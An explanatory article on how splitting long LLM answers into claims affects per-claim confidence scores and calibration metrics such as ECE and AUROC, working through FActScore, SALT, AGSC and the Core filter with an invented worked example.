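# How Splitting an Answer into Claims Changes Per-Claim Confidence and Calibration

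## How a long answer becomes a list of scored claims

When asked for a biography, a large language model may write several paragraphs in which most statements are true and some are false. Researchers in uncertainty quantification try to estimate the probability that an answer is right. It is clear what that probability means for a one-word answer to a trivia question, but not for a biography. Since about 2023, researchers have commonly split long answers into short statements, called claims, and given each claim its own probability. They then compare these probabilities with how often the claims are true.

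How an answer is split affects what the confidence scores measure. Whoever designs the split decides how many claims there are, how much each one asserts and how it is worded, and the final scores apply to those claims.

### Why a single score falls short

Abbasli, Wang, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, describe an answer with four claims, three of them correct, for which the system reports an overall confidence of 0.7. That is a reasonable estimate of how much of the answer is true, but a reader who has to act on one of the claims still doesn't know whether it is the wrong one. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, point out that finding and repairing the faulty part of a long output is more efficient than throwing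 away a mostly correct answer.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) observes that researchers have mostly tested existing confidence estimation methods on questions with short answers, and that most of these methods need some adaptation before they can score a claim inside a long answer. One adaptation is to generate several questions about the claim and average the uncertainty across those questions.

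Sentences are the easiest smaller unit to use because a simple program can find them, but they are often too big to score as single claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by the ChatGPT of that time. In 40% of those sentences, Wikipedia supported some pieces but not others.

### From answer to comparison

The procedure has five steps: generate an answer, decompose it, score each claim, label each claim, and compare the scores with the labels. A single sentence is enough to follow them through. The sentence is invented, and so are the person and every number attached to her:

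> Mara Lind, who reportedly began as a nurse, was elected to the city council in 1987 and served until about 1995.

Suppose a model writes this as its source answer. If the confidence signal (the procedure that scores a claim) relies on agreement among resampled answers, the model must also answer the same question several more times. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) drew ten extra answers per question in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*.

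The decomposer then turns the source answer into a list of claims. It may be a rule, such as a sentence splitter, or a second language model with instructions. Abbasli and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini and ask for self-contained claims of at most 15 words with the pronouns resolved. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains the answering model to write its reasoning as claims with a confidence beside each, so it needs no separate decomposer. The table shows two ways of splitting the Mara Lind sentence. The labels assume the records show that she had been a nurse, won her seat in 1989 and left in 1995.

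| Split | Claim | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Mara Lind reportedly began as a nurse. | 0.8 | yes |
| Coarse | Mara Lind was elected to the city council in 1987 and served until about 1995. | 0.5 | no |
| Fine | Mara Lind began as a nurse. | 0.8 | yes |
| Fine | Mara Lind was elected to the city council. | 0.9 | yes |
| Fine | Mara Lind was elected in 1987. | 0.6 | no |
| Fine | Mara Lind served on the city council. | 0.9 | yes |
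| Fine | Mara Lind served until 1995. | 0.7 | yes |

The scores in the third column could come from the probabilities that the model gives to the claim's tokens, from a percentage that the model states when asked, or from the share of resampled answers that contain the same claim. Abbasli and colleagues allow a mixture,

$$\text{conf}(c) = \alpha\,\text{freq}(c) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{ver}(c),$$

where freq is the share of resampled answers containing claim *c*, ver is a stated confidence or an average token probability, and the weight α can be anything from 0 to 1.

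For the last column, a human or machine verifier checks each claim against reference text. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash both to split the answers and to compare each claim with the relevant Wikipedia article. The result is a list of pairs, which *Think Through Uncertainty* writes as a confidence *p* between 0 and 1 and a label *z* that is either 0 or 1. The later calculations use only these pairs, so they can't recover anything lost in the split.

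### FActScore and what it measured

The method took its now familiar form in FActScore, which had another purpose. Min and colleagues wanted to measure factual precision, the share of the information in a text that a trusted source supports. Their unit was the "atomic fact", a short sentence conveying one piece of information. They compare it to the summarization content unit, which Nenkova and Passonneau had described in 2004. For an answer *y* with atomic facts *A* and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

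$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts that it did not decline to answer.

Min and colleagues asked each of three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, split each biography into facts, and human annotators revised the split. Other annotators marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. In 2023 InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. The human work cost about $4 a biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic estimator. Its best version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

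FActScore doesn't take a model's confidence into account. Two models, each with half of its claims true, get the same FActScore even if one assigns high confidence to its true claims and low confidence to its false ones, while the other assigns confidence at random. FActScore also doesn't measure recall, so a model can do well by saying little.

The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, uses the same two steps and assumptions. The equal weighting has carried over into calibration work, where each claim normally counts once.

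The two-point accuracy applies less well to calibration because it measures a gap between averages, where wrongly accepting a false claim offsets wrongly rejecting a true one. Calibration measurements pair each label with a score, so these mistakes cancel only if the claims have similar scores.

### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy. Write *S* for a claim's score and *Z* for its label, with 1 for correct. Perfect calibration means

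$$P(Z = 1 \mid S = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Claims scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, claims scored 0.3 are correct 30% of the time, and so on. With finite data few claims share exactly the same score, so researchers group similar scores into bins. The expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where *N* is the number of claims, *n_b* the number in bin *b*, acc(*b*) the share of them that are correct and conf(*b*) their mean score.

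In an example with ten claims, five have a score of 0.9, and four of those are correct. The other five have a score of 0.6, and two of those are correct. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the claims, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The other common measure, AUROC, concerns order. It is the probability that a correct claim, picked at random, has a higher score than an incorrect one picked at random, with ties counting half:

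$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{correct}} > S_{\text{incorrect}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{correct}} = S_{\text{incorrect}}).$$

The example has six correct and four incorrect claims, which makes 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect claim. The correct claim scores higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

ECE can improve while AUROC stays the same or falls. If the 0.9s change to 0.8 and the 0.6s to 0.4, the ECE drops to zero while the AUROC stays at 0.71. If all ten claims instead get a score of 0.6, their overall accuracy, the ECE is again zero but the AUROC falls to 0.5. This second case occurs when a system copies one well-judged score for the whole answer onto every claim in it. Abbasli and colleagues saw the first case in practice with Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions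 built around popular misconceptions. Temperature scaling, a standard way of stretching or squeezing scores after the fact, cut the ECE of the model's answer-level scores from 0.386 to 0.154 and left the AUROC at 0.794.

AUROC also depends on which claims are paired. If the pairs are drawn from all answers pooled, a system can get a high AUROC by giving high scores to everything it writes about famous people and low scores to everything it writes about obscure ones. Amit and colleagues therefore also compute AUROC from pairs within the same answer, which is closer to what a reader of one answer needs.

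### Calibration claim by claim

The formal definition for long answers comes from Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, which appeared in its published version in December 2025. They define two versions. At the level of the whole response, the label is the share of claims that are true, and the confidence should match it. At the level of claims, each claim *c_i* has a label *y_i* of 0 or 1, and the model is calibrated if

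$$P\bigl(y_i \mid f(c_i)_{y_i} = \beta_i\bigr) = \beta_i \quad \text{for all } \beta_i \in [0,1],$$

where *f(c_i)* with the subscript *y_i* is the probability that the model assigns to that label. Of the claims to which it gives a 70% chance of being true, 70% should be true.

They tested seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, released in 2023 and 2024, on biographies and two other sets of long-form questions. GPT-4o split the responses into claims and checked them. They computed each claim's confidence in five ways and averaged the claim scores to score the response. Calibration was generally worse for claims than for responses. For example, when confidence was Mistral-7B's probability of answering "True" to a claim shown with its topic, the ECE on biographies was 8.3% for responses and 24.8% for the individual claims in them. Their tables for the three smallest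 models allow 45 such comparisons. The ECE is higher for claims in 41 of them, and the other four differ by less than one percentage point.

Averaging explains some of this gap. Suppose every answer has two claims, one scored 0.9 and one scored 0.5, and that claims of either kind are true 70% of the time. The mean score and the mean accuracy are both 0.7, so responses look perfectly calibrated over many answers because the overconfidence on one claim cancels the underconfidence on the other. At the claim level, the ECE is 0.2. A good response-level figure is therefore weak evidence about the calibration of individual claims, but the result doesn't prove that models judge single claims worse than whole answers.

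The shortfall persists in somewhat newer models. In 2026, Bouchard and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 4 with a wide range of signals based on resampling. Most claim-level scores were moderately calibrated at best, with an ECE rarely below 0.1.

### Putting the decomposer into the definition

Zhang and colleagues' definition starts from an answer that is already in pieces. To see what the pieces contribute, write the decomposer *D* into it. Let *a* be the source answer, *s*(*c*) the score of a claim and *V*(*c*) the verifier's label:

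$$P\bigl(V(c) = 1 \mid c \in D(a),\; s(c) = p\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Let *D* be the method that splits an answer into claims. The confidence scores are calibrated if, among the claims in *D*(answer) with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct. Changing *D* changes which population of claims the probability refers to.

In the table for Mara Lind, for example, the mean confidence under the coarse split is 0.65 and half the claims are correct, so the model looks overconfident by 0.15. Under the fine split, the mean confidence is 0.78 and four in five claims are correct, so the gap is only 0.02. Both splits come from the same sentence, with the same mistake about the year. Under the coarse split, that mistake makes a whole claim false even though other parts of it are true. This follows from how probabilities combine when a claim has several parts.

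Real splits differ on this scale. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran several decomposers over the same machine-written biographies. One method produced an average of 20.0 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, and another produced 42.3. Bouchard and colleagues split the same answers into sentences and into claims. For Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, 72.3% of the claims were correct, compared with 46.2% of the sentences. Among the scores that compare each unit with the resampled answers, the best had an AUROC of 0.794 on claims and 0.678 on sentences. The two kinds of unit differ in more than size, because the claim-level figures include only objective claims, while the sentence-level figures include all sentences.

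Amit and colleagues removed most of that ambiguity by using tasks with a single exact answer, such as multiplying matrices, where a unit is either one entry or a whole row. Across more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, pooled AUROC was clearly better for the larger units. Within single answers, many models' AUROC on the small units was between 0.45 and 0.7. ECE differed much less between the two sizes, which is some evidence, though perhaps not much, that changing the split doesn't always seriously harm calibration. They reported ECE after rescaling the scores with whichever method worked best, and rescaling can reduce such differences. Their units are also spans of the original output, whereas a decomposer for prose usually rewrites the text.

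A reported calibration error therefore depends on the model, the confidence signal, the verifier, the decomposer and the set of questions. Abbasli and colleagues' method gave GPT-4o an ECE of 0.006 on ordinary trivia and 0.412 on TruthfulQA. The confidence signal also differed between the two results, since the first used only agreement between samples and the second used only stated confidence.

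### Three routes from the split to the score

A split can distort the final figure by changing which claims count, what text the confidence signal scores, or what text the verifier labels.

The number of claims can change even when every remaining claim keeps its score and label. In the fine split above, "served on the city council" adds almost nothing to "was elected to the city council", but it counts as one more easy success in the average. FActScore includes irrelevant facts in the denominator, which gives ChatGPT a score of 58.3%. Excluding them would raise it to roughly 65%. The choice of which claims to count matters even more for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Abbasli and colleagues found that extracting claims from all of DeepSeek-R1's working produced many intermediate claims with poorly calibrated confidence, and they recommend extracting claims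 only from the final answer.

The model never wrote "Mara Lind was elected in 1987" as a separate sentence, and its confidence in that sentence may differ from its confidence when it wrote the original. Zhang and colleagues in effect tested how much context matters by asking models whether a claim was true with and without its topic, keeping the claims and labels the same. On biographies, adding the topic lowered Mistral-7B's ECE from 30.2% to 24.8% but raised Llama-3-8B's from 32.6% to 35.5%. Restoring context can therefore improve or worsen calibration, depending on the model.

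The verifier also reads the extracted claim, usually without the original sentence. If Mara Lind had left the council in 1994, the verifier would accept "served until about 1995" but reject "served until 1995". Dropping "about" therefore changes both the text that gets a confidence score and the text that gets a truth label. If the model's confidence falls by as much as the claim's chance of being true, the ECE may hardly change, even though it is now calculated on a claim the model didn't make. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 samples by hand and estimated GPT-4o's error rate for splitting and labelling at 6.4%. That figure combines missing claims, claims split too far and wrong truth verdicts, and can't be broken down into separate rates for the two steps.

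## Claim size and the probability that all parts are true

A merged claim, such as the coarse claim about when Mara Lind was elected and how long she served, contains two or more statements that could be true or false separately, and it is correct only if all of them are true. Its chance of being correct therefore can't exceed that of its least likely part, and is usually lower. How much lower depends on the number of parts and whether their errors tend to occur together.

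### The arithmetic of merged claims

Suppose a model writes one sentence about each of 100 people, and each sentence gives a birthplace, a profession, an employer, a date and a prize. Each of these five details is correct in 90 of the 100 sentences. If the errors are independent, about 59% of the sentences (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) have no errors.

The 100 sentences contain 50 errors, ten of each kind. If the errors aren't independent, the number of entirely correct sentences depends on where they fall. That number ranges from 50, if no two errors share a sentence, to 90, if all the errors fall in the same ten sentences.

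The same reasoning works for any number of parts. If the parts *A₁*, …, *A_k* are true with probabilities *p₁*, …, *p_k*, then

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_k) \;\le\; \min_i p_i .$$

The upper bound holds because whenever all the parts are true, the least likely part is true as well. For the lower bound, note that the merged claim fails when at least one part is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities of error, since the sum counts a sentence with two errors twice. Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds, and they require no assumption about how the errors are related. For parts that are each true with probability 0.9, they give:

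| Parts | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Suppose the confidence signal gives every part a score of 0.9, which is perfectly calibrated, and gives each merged claim the average of its parts. The merged claims also score 0.9, but with independent errors only 59% of them are correct, so the ECE rises from zero to 0.31. It could be anywhere from zero to 0.40, depending on how the errors are distributed across the merged claims. The model looks overconfident even though only the claim size has changed.

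The average is a reasonable estimate of the share of the parts that are true. When Bouchard and colleagues compared whole-answer scores with the share of correct units in each answer, simple averaging gave the best correlations overall. Taking the lowest unit score instead reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But averaging is a problem when the label requires every part to be true. A mean of token probabilities can have this problem too, because it doesn't automatically fall as a claim gets longer.

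Taking the lowest score doesn't help in the five-part example, since the lowest score is also 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.59, which is correct if the errors are independent. If the errors always coincide, 0.59 is too low by 0.31, and if they never coincide, it is too high by 0.09. No formula that uses only the separate scores can be right in all these cases, because the scores don't show how the errors are related.

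Merging also makes a "false" label less informative. If a merged claim has five independent parts, each with a 0.9 probability of being true, a false claim contains 1.2 wrong parts on average. A system that deletes the whole claim therefore also deletes nearly four true parts on average.

### Fragments of one fact

Splitting an answer further doesn't always produce claims that can be right or wrong separately. The instructions that Bouchard and colleagues gave their decomposer include an example that splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. Three of them are that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If the longest is true, so are the other two, and if he was never a Command Module Pilot, all three are false. Another example, about Emory University,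 lists as separate claims that it competes in the Atlantic Coast Conference and that it is part of the ACC, which is the same conference.

Multiplying the probabilities of claims gives the wrong result when the claims overlap. Five restatements of a single fact, each with a 0.9 chance of being true, have a 0.9 chance of all being true. A system that multiplies their scores gets 0.59 and looks underconfident. Nested claims also constrain the scores, because a claim that includes a date can't be more probable than the same claim without it. A signal that scores each claim separately may violate this constraint, and an ECE calculated over all the claims wouldn't necessarily reveal the violation.

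Over-splitting makes a measurement look more precise than it is. If 1,000 claims are independent and 80% of them are correct, the standard error of that accuracy is 1.3 percentage points. If the claims come in 200 groups of five that are always all true or all false, there are only 200 independent observations, and the standard error is 2.8 points. ECE and AUROC are also noisier than the number of claims would suggest. One remedy is to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole answers, which keeps related claims together.

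### Claims and sentences in the same answers

The gap between claims and sentences in Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies also appears in the other four models that Bouchard and colleagues tested. They asked each model for biographies of 500 people and for facts about a total of 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

The table gives their results for the biographies. For each unit size, it shows the AUROC of the best signal. The number of claims per sentence is the average number of claims in an answer divided by the average number of sentences.

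| Model | Claims correct | Sentences correct | AUROC, claims | AUROC, sentences | Claims per sentence | Independent claims that would explain the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 72.3% | 46.2% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.3% | 45.5% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.7% | 34.7% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 53.2% | 0.73 | 0.65 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
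| Llama 4 | 68.6% | 41.1% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The last column is calculated as if every claim had the same accuracy *a* and errors were independent. A sentence with *k* claims would then be correct with probability *aᵏ*. Setting this equal to the sentence accuracy *s* gives *k* = ln *s* / ln *a*. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, *k* is ln 0.462 / ln 0.723, or about 2.4.

The sentences contain about twice as many claims. If errors in the 4.9 claims per sentence were independent, only about 20% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's sentences would be correct, less than half the measured share. The same calculation for the science and geography answers gives 1.8 to 2.0 independent claims per sentence, but those sentences contain 4.6 to 6.6 claims.

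Some of this difference arises because the claim accuracy covers only objective claims, while the count of claims per sentence also includes subjective ones, such as praise. Bouchard and colleagues give the number of objective claims only for Llama 4. Its biographies contain 7,972 objective claims in 2,701 sentences, or about 3.0 per sentence. If these claims were independent, 33% of the sentences would be correct, which is much closer to the measured 41.1%. The difference remains large in Llama 4's science and geography answers, where nearly all the claims were objective. These answers have 4.4 objective claims per sentence, so 25% of the sentences would be correct if the claims were independent, but the measured figure is 54.1%.

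The subjective material may also have lowered the sentence accuracy. The verifier was told to accept only what the Wikipedia article directly supports, so one unsupported compliment could make an otherwise correct sentence count as wrong. Removing such material from both sides of the comparison would probably raise the sentence accuracy, which would imply even stronger dependence between the claims.

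Overlapping claims are one likely cause of that dependence. Another is that the model is much more accurate on some subjects than others, which makes errors cluster even if no claim repeats another. Suppose each claim is 95% likely to be true in half of the sentences and 50% likely in the other half, so the average claim accuracy is 72.5%. If each sentence has five claims and errors within a sentence are independent, 77% of the easy sentences and 3% of the hard ones are entirely correct, or 40% overall. A calculation that uses only the average accuracy gives 20%.

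The best AUROC was 0.05 to 0.12 higher for claims than for sentences across both sets of questions and all five models. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that errors are inherently harder to detect in sentences. They may be right, but the sentence figures also include subjective material, and two machine verifiers agreed less often about sentences than about claims.

### Which scores fall when claims are merged

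Three of the signals in this comparison use the same natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The entailment score is the average probability that a resampled answer entails the unit. The non-contradiction score is one minus the average probability of contradiction. Contrasted entailment leaves out the neutral category and divides the probability of entailment by the sum of the probabilities of entailment and contradiction.

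Merging claims into a sentence should affect the entailment and non-contradiction scores differently. If a resampled answer supports four of a sentence's five statements and doesn't mention the fifth, the entailment score should fall because the answer doesn't entail the whole sentence. The non-contradiction score can stay high because nothing in the answer contradicts the sentence. The ECE results for the biographies fit this account for four of the five models. Each cell shows the figure for claims first, then the figure for sentences.

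| Model | Entailment | Contrasted entailment | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.19 / 0.47 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.12 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.18 / 0.43 | 0.27 / 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.41 |
| Llama 4 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.61 / 0.42 |

For Gemini-2.5-Flash, accuracy is 0.26 lower for sentences than for claims, and the ECE of the non-contradiction score is 0.28 higher. This is roughly what would happen if the score stayed the same and only the accuracy changed. The ECE of the entailment score is only 0.04 higher.

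Llama 4 is the exception. Its non-contradiction score has an ECE of 0.61 on claims, which is too high to come from overconfidence alone. Since 68.6% of the claims are correct, scoring every claim 1 would give an ECE of only 0.31. Many of the scores must therefore have been too low, and Bouchard and colleagues don't explain why. On the science and geography questions, Llama 4 follows the same pattern as the other models, with an ECE of 0.23 for claims and 0.43 for sentences.

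Merging claims into sentences can also improve the ECE of a score that is too low. One question-based signal counts only exact repetitions of an answer. On Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, its ECE is 0.42 for claims and 0.10 for sentences, but its AUROC rises only from 0.60 to 0.63. Much of the improvement in ECE probably comes from accuracy falling towards scores that were already low. A low sentence-level ECE therefore does not show that a signal recognizes false sentences well.

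### A test with exact answers

The exact-answer tasks of Amit and colleagues belong to SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), a set of problems that a program generates together with their complete answers. The main results use six tasks. Two require matrix calculations, and the other four are predicting the output of Python code, deriving truth values from logical formulas, writing the complementary letters of a DNA sequence, and listing all the words of a given category in the order they appear in a text.

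In SALT, atoms are small units, such as matrix entries, and lines are larger units, such as rows. A unit counts as correct only if it exactly matches the unit in the same position in the correct answer, so no human or model has to judge it. This matters for measuring ranking because random errors in the labels pull AUROC towards 0.5. The six tasks contain 1,748 problems and 54,797 atoms. More than half of the atoms belong to the DNA task, so Amit and colleagues calculated each measure for each task and then averaged the results.

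The DNA task also gives direct evidence about dependence between errors. Each output letter follows from a fixed rule, so an earlier mistake doesn't change the correct answer for a later letter. Amit and colleagues changed some of the letters a model had already written, from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct, and then had the model generate the next letter again. Introducing errors lowered the chance that the next letter was correct by at least twice as much as fixing errors raised it. After separating out the influence of length, they estimated that the chance of a correct letter near the start of an answer was 0.92 when all the earlier letters were correct and 0.25 when none were.

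Logically independent parts can still be right or wrong together, because the model generates each part based on its earlier output. When this happens, the probability that a whole line is correct is higher than the product of its parts' individual probabilities. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect in biographies, though a wrong birth year may affect later statements differently from the way a wrong letter affects the rest of a DNA sequence.

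### Why larger units were easier to rank

The advantage of lines over atoms in SALT's pooled AUROC was significant across the models (*p* = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹). In the biography result, by contrast, the smaller units were easier to rank.

Both results can be right, because merging can raise or lower AUROC. The direction depends largely on whether the easy and hard parts are in separate units or mixed in the same unit.

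Suppose a model multiplies matrices and gets 95% of the entries right in easy ones and 60% in hard ones, with equal numbers of entries from each. Its confidence depends only on whether the matrix is easy or hard. The AUROC for entries is 0.75. If each row has five entries with independent errors, 77% of the easy rows and 8% of the hard rows are correct, and the AUROC for rows is 0.86. The AUROC is higher for rows because merging entries widens the accuracy gap between easy and hard matrices. Within any one matrix, all the confidence scores are the same, so the AUROC is 0.5 for both entries and rows.

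Suppose every sentence in a biography contains two claims that are each 95% likely to be true and one that is 40% likely. If the confidence scores match these probabilities, the AUROC for claims is 0.84. If each sentence instead gets the average of its three scores, all sentences have the same score and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The claim scores could distinguish a person's profession from an uncertain date, but averaging removes that difference because each sentence contains both.

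The entries of a matrix are much alike, while a sentence in a biography often mixes well-known facts with obscure ones. This difference would explain why the two studies disagree, and it fits the finding that many models in SALT rank atoms little better than chance within a single answer, but neither study tests the explanation directly. The studies also use different signals. Amit and colleagues relied mainly on the token probabilities of the original text, while Bouchard and colleagues relied mainly on agreement between answers. Among the token-based signals, the sum of log-probabilities ranked SALT's units best. This sum is the logarithm of a product, so unlike an average, it falls when text is added to a unit.

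Amit and colleagues don't claim to fully explain the gap between atoms and lines. It was fairly small in the DNA task and much larger in the word-listing task, so they suggest that it may have several causes. One possible cause is how the parts of an answer depend on the input and on each other. In the logic task, for example, the model may have to derive one value before it can derive the next.

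Strict matching by position is another possibility. If a model leaves out the second word of a list, every later word moves up one place and usually counts as wrong, even if the model copied it correctly and had good reason to be confident. When Amit and colleagues used an alignment method that allows for gaps, measured accuracy rose, especially in the logic task. They kept strict matching for the main analysis because a correct value in the wrong place can be as harmful as a wrong value.

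The difference in ECE is much smaller and slightly favors atoms. A test in the paper's appendix gives a *p*-value of 3.06 × 10⁻⁶ for the average over all tasks, but the advantage is significant individually only for DNA and word listing. Most of the biography results also favor atoms.

Rescaling the scores probably explains much of why the difference is so small. The method that gave the lowest ECE sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct units in the same bin of a training set. If lines with a raw score of 0.9 are correct 59% of the time, rescaling gives them a score of about 0.59, which removes the overconfidence caused by merging. ECE can therefore be similar for atoms and lines after rescaling even if the two differed greatly before it. A developer who changes the size of the claims should also refit the rescaling with labels for claims of the new size.

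### Splitting only some sentences

Smaller claims take more computation to score. Bouchard and colleagues needed about 250 comparisons per question to check claims against the resampled answers, but only about 50 to check sentences. On one graphics processor, scoring claims took 2.5 hours per model and dataset, while scoring sentences took half an hour. Splitting the answers into claims required further computation. They tested only these two sizes and suggest that an intermediate size might work better.

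Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, use both sizes in the same answer. Their method samples five answers, takes one of them as the answer to be scored, and splits it into sentences. An inference model compares every sentence with each of the other four answers, and the method averages the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. If neutrality isn't the most likely category, the sentence stays whole. If it is, the method calculates the gap

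$$\Delta(s) = \bigl|\bar P(\text{entail} \mid s) - \bar P(\text{contradict} \mid s)\bigr|.$$

A gap above 0.1 means that the sentence is split into claims, whose uncertainties are then averaged. With a smaller gap, the method treats the sentence as irrelevant and leaves it out. Three invented sentences show how the rule works:

| Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
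| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | not needed | keep whole |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | split into claims |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.01 | leave out |

AGSC scores the whole answer by grouping units by topic and giving the main topics more weight. Luo and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B on 500 biographies and on 380 questions from LongFact, a dataset covering 38 topics. They measured how strongly the answers' uncertainty correlated with their FActScores. AGSC had the strongest correlation in most settings and took about 60% less time than splitting every sentence. The correlation was clearly weaker on both datasets when they removed the adaptive step, and also when they kept the sentences AGSC would leave out and gave them a fixed uncertainty of 0.5.

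The correlations weren't always strong. On LongFact with Llama-3-70B, the rank correlation between uncertainty and factuality was −0.229, where −1 would be ideal. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the scores are calibrated, because every score could be too high by the same amount.

The rule also has weaknesses for finding individual errors. A sentence with four true statements and one false one may count as contradicted, in which case it stays whole and its score doesn't identify the false part. The third row of the table could describe a polite closing remark, or just as easily an invented prize that no other answer mentions. Resampling methods usually treat a detail that doesn't recur as a warning sign, but AGSC would leave the prize out of the calculation, so the false statement wouldn't affect the answer's score.

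## Which claims are counted: trivial, repeated, unverifiable and missing ones

ECE and AUROC are averages over a list of claims, so they depend on which claims are on the list as well as on the scores. A decomposer may add claims that nobody could get wrong, repeat a fact several times, or drop statements that are hard to check. The model may also leave facts out of its answer.

### Adding claims that are almost certain to be true

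Suppose a decomposer extracts ten substantive claims, such as dates and employers, from an answer. Each claim gets a confidence score of 0.8, and five are correct. The ECE is 0.30, the gap between the confidence of 0.8 and the accuracy of 0.5. The AUROC is 0.5 because every correct claim ties with every incorrect one.

Another decomposer extracts the same ten claims plus ten trivial ones, such as "Mara Lind is a person" and "Mara Lind had a job". The trivial claims are all true and all score 0.99. The original claims still have a gap of 0.30, while the trivial ones have a gap of 0.01, so the ECE falls to 0.155. With 15 correct claims and 5 incorrect ones, there are 75 pairs. The correct claim scores higher in 50 of them and ties in 25, so the AUROC rises to 62.5/75, or about 0.83. Both metrics improve even though the model's confidence and accuracy on the dates and employers are unchanged.

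The change also depends on how the signal scores the trivial claims:

| Claims in the list | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten substantive claims | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 10 trivial claims scored 0.99 | 0.155 | 0.83 |
| The same, plus 30 trivial claims scored 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| The same, plus 10 trivial claims scored 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 10 trivial claims scored 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

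A signal that gives every claim 0.8 has the lowest ECE in the table, even though it scores trivial and doubtful claims the same. All 20 claims fall in one bin, and the trivial ones raise that bin's accuracy to 0.75. A signal based on resampled answers could produce the last row if those answers don't mention something as obvious as having had a job.

Calculating AUROC within each answer doesn't solve the problem, because trivial and substantive claims usually come from the same answer.

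### How Core removes trivial and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, studied the same weakness in factual precision. They point out that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could reach perfect precision by writing ten times that he is human. To test this, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B to write either uninformative biographies or ones that repeat an easy fact in different words. The model's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for the uninformative ones and 78.0% for the repetitive ones.

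Their remedy, Core, is a filter that runs after decomposition and before verification. It starts with a list *H* of stock claims that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X exists". An inference model estimates how probable each extracted claim *c* is, given each stock claim *h*. The claim's weight is

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\bigl[-\log P(c \mid h)\bigr].$$

A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Core leaves out any extracted claim that a stock claim entails.

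Core then checks every pair of claims for entailment and selects the set with the highest total weight:

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i w_i x_i, \quad x_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if either claim entails the other.}$$

Here *x_i* is 1 if claim *i* stays in the list. Another constraint requires a chosen share of the selected claims to follow from their source sentences, since decomposers sometimes add unsupported claims.

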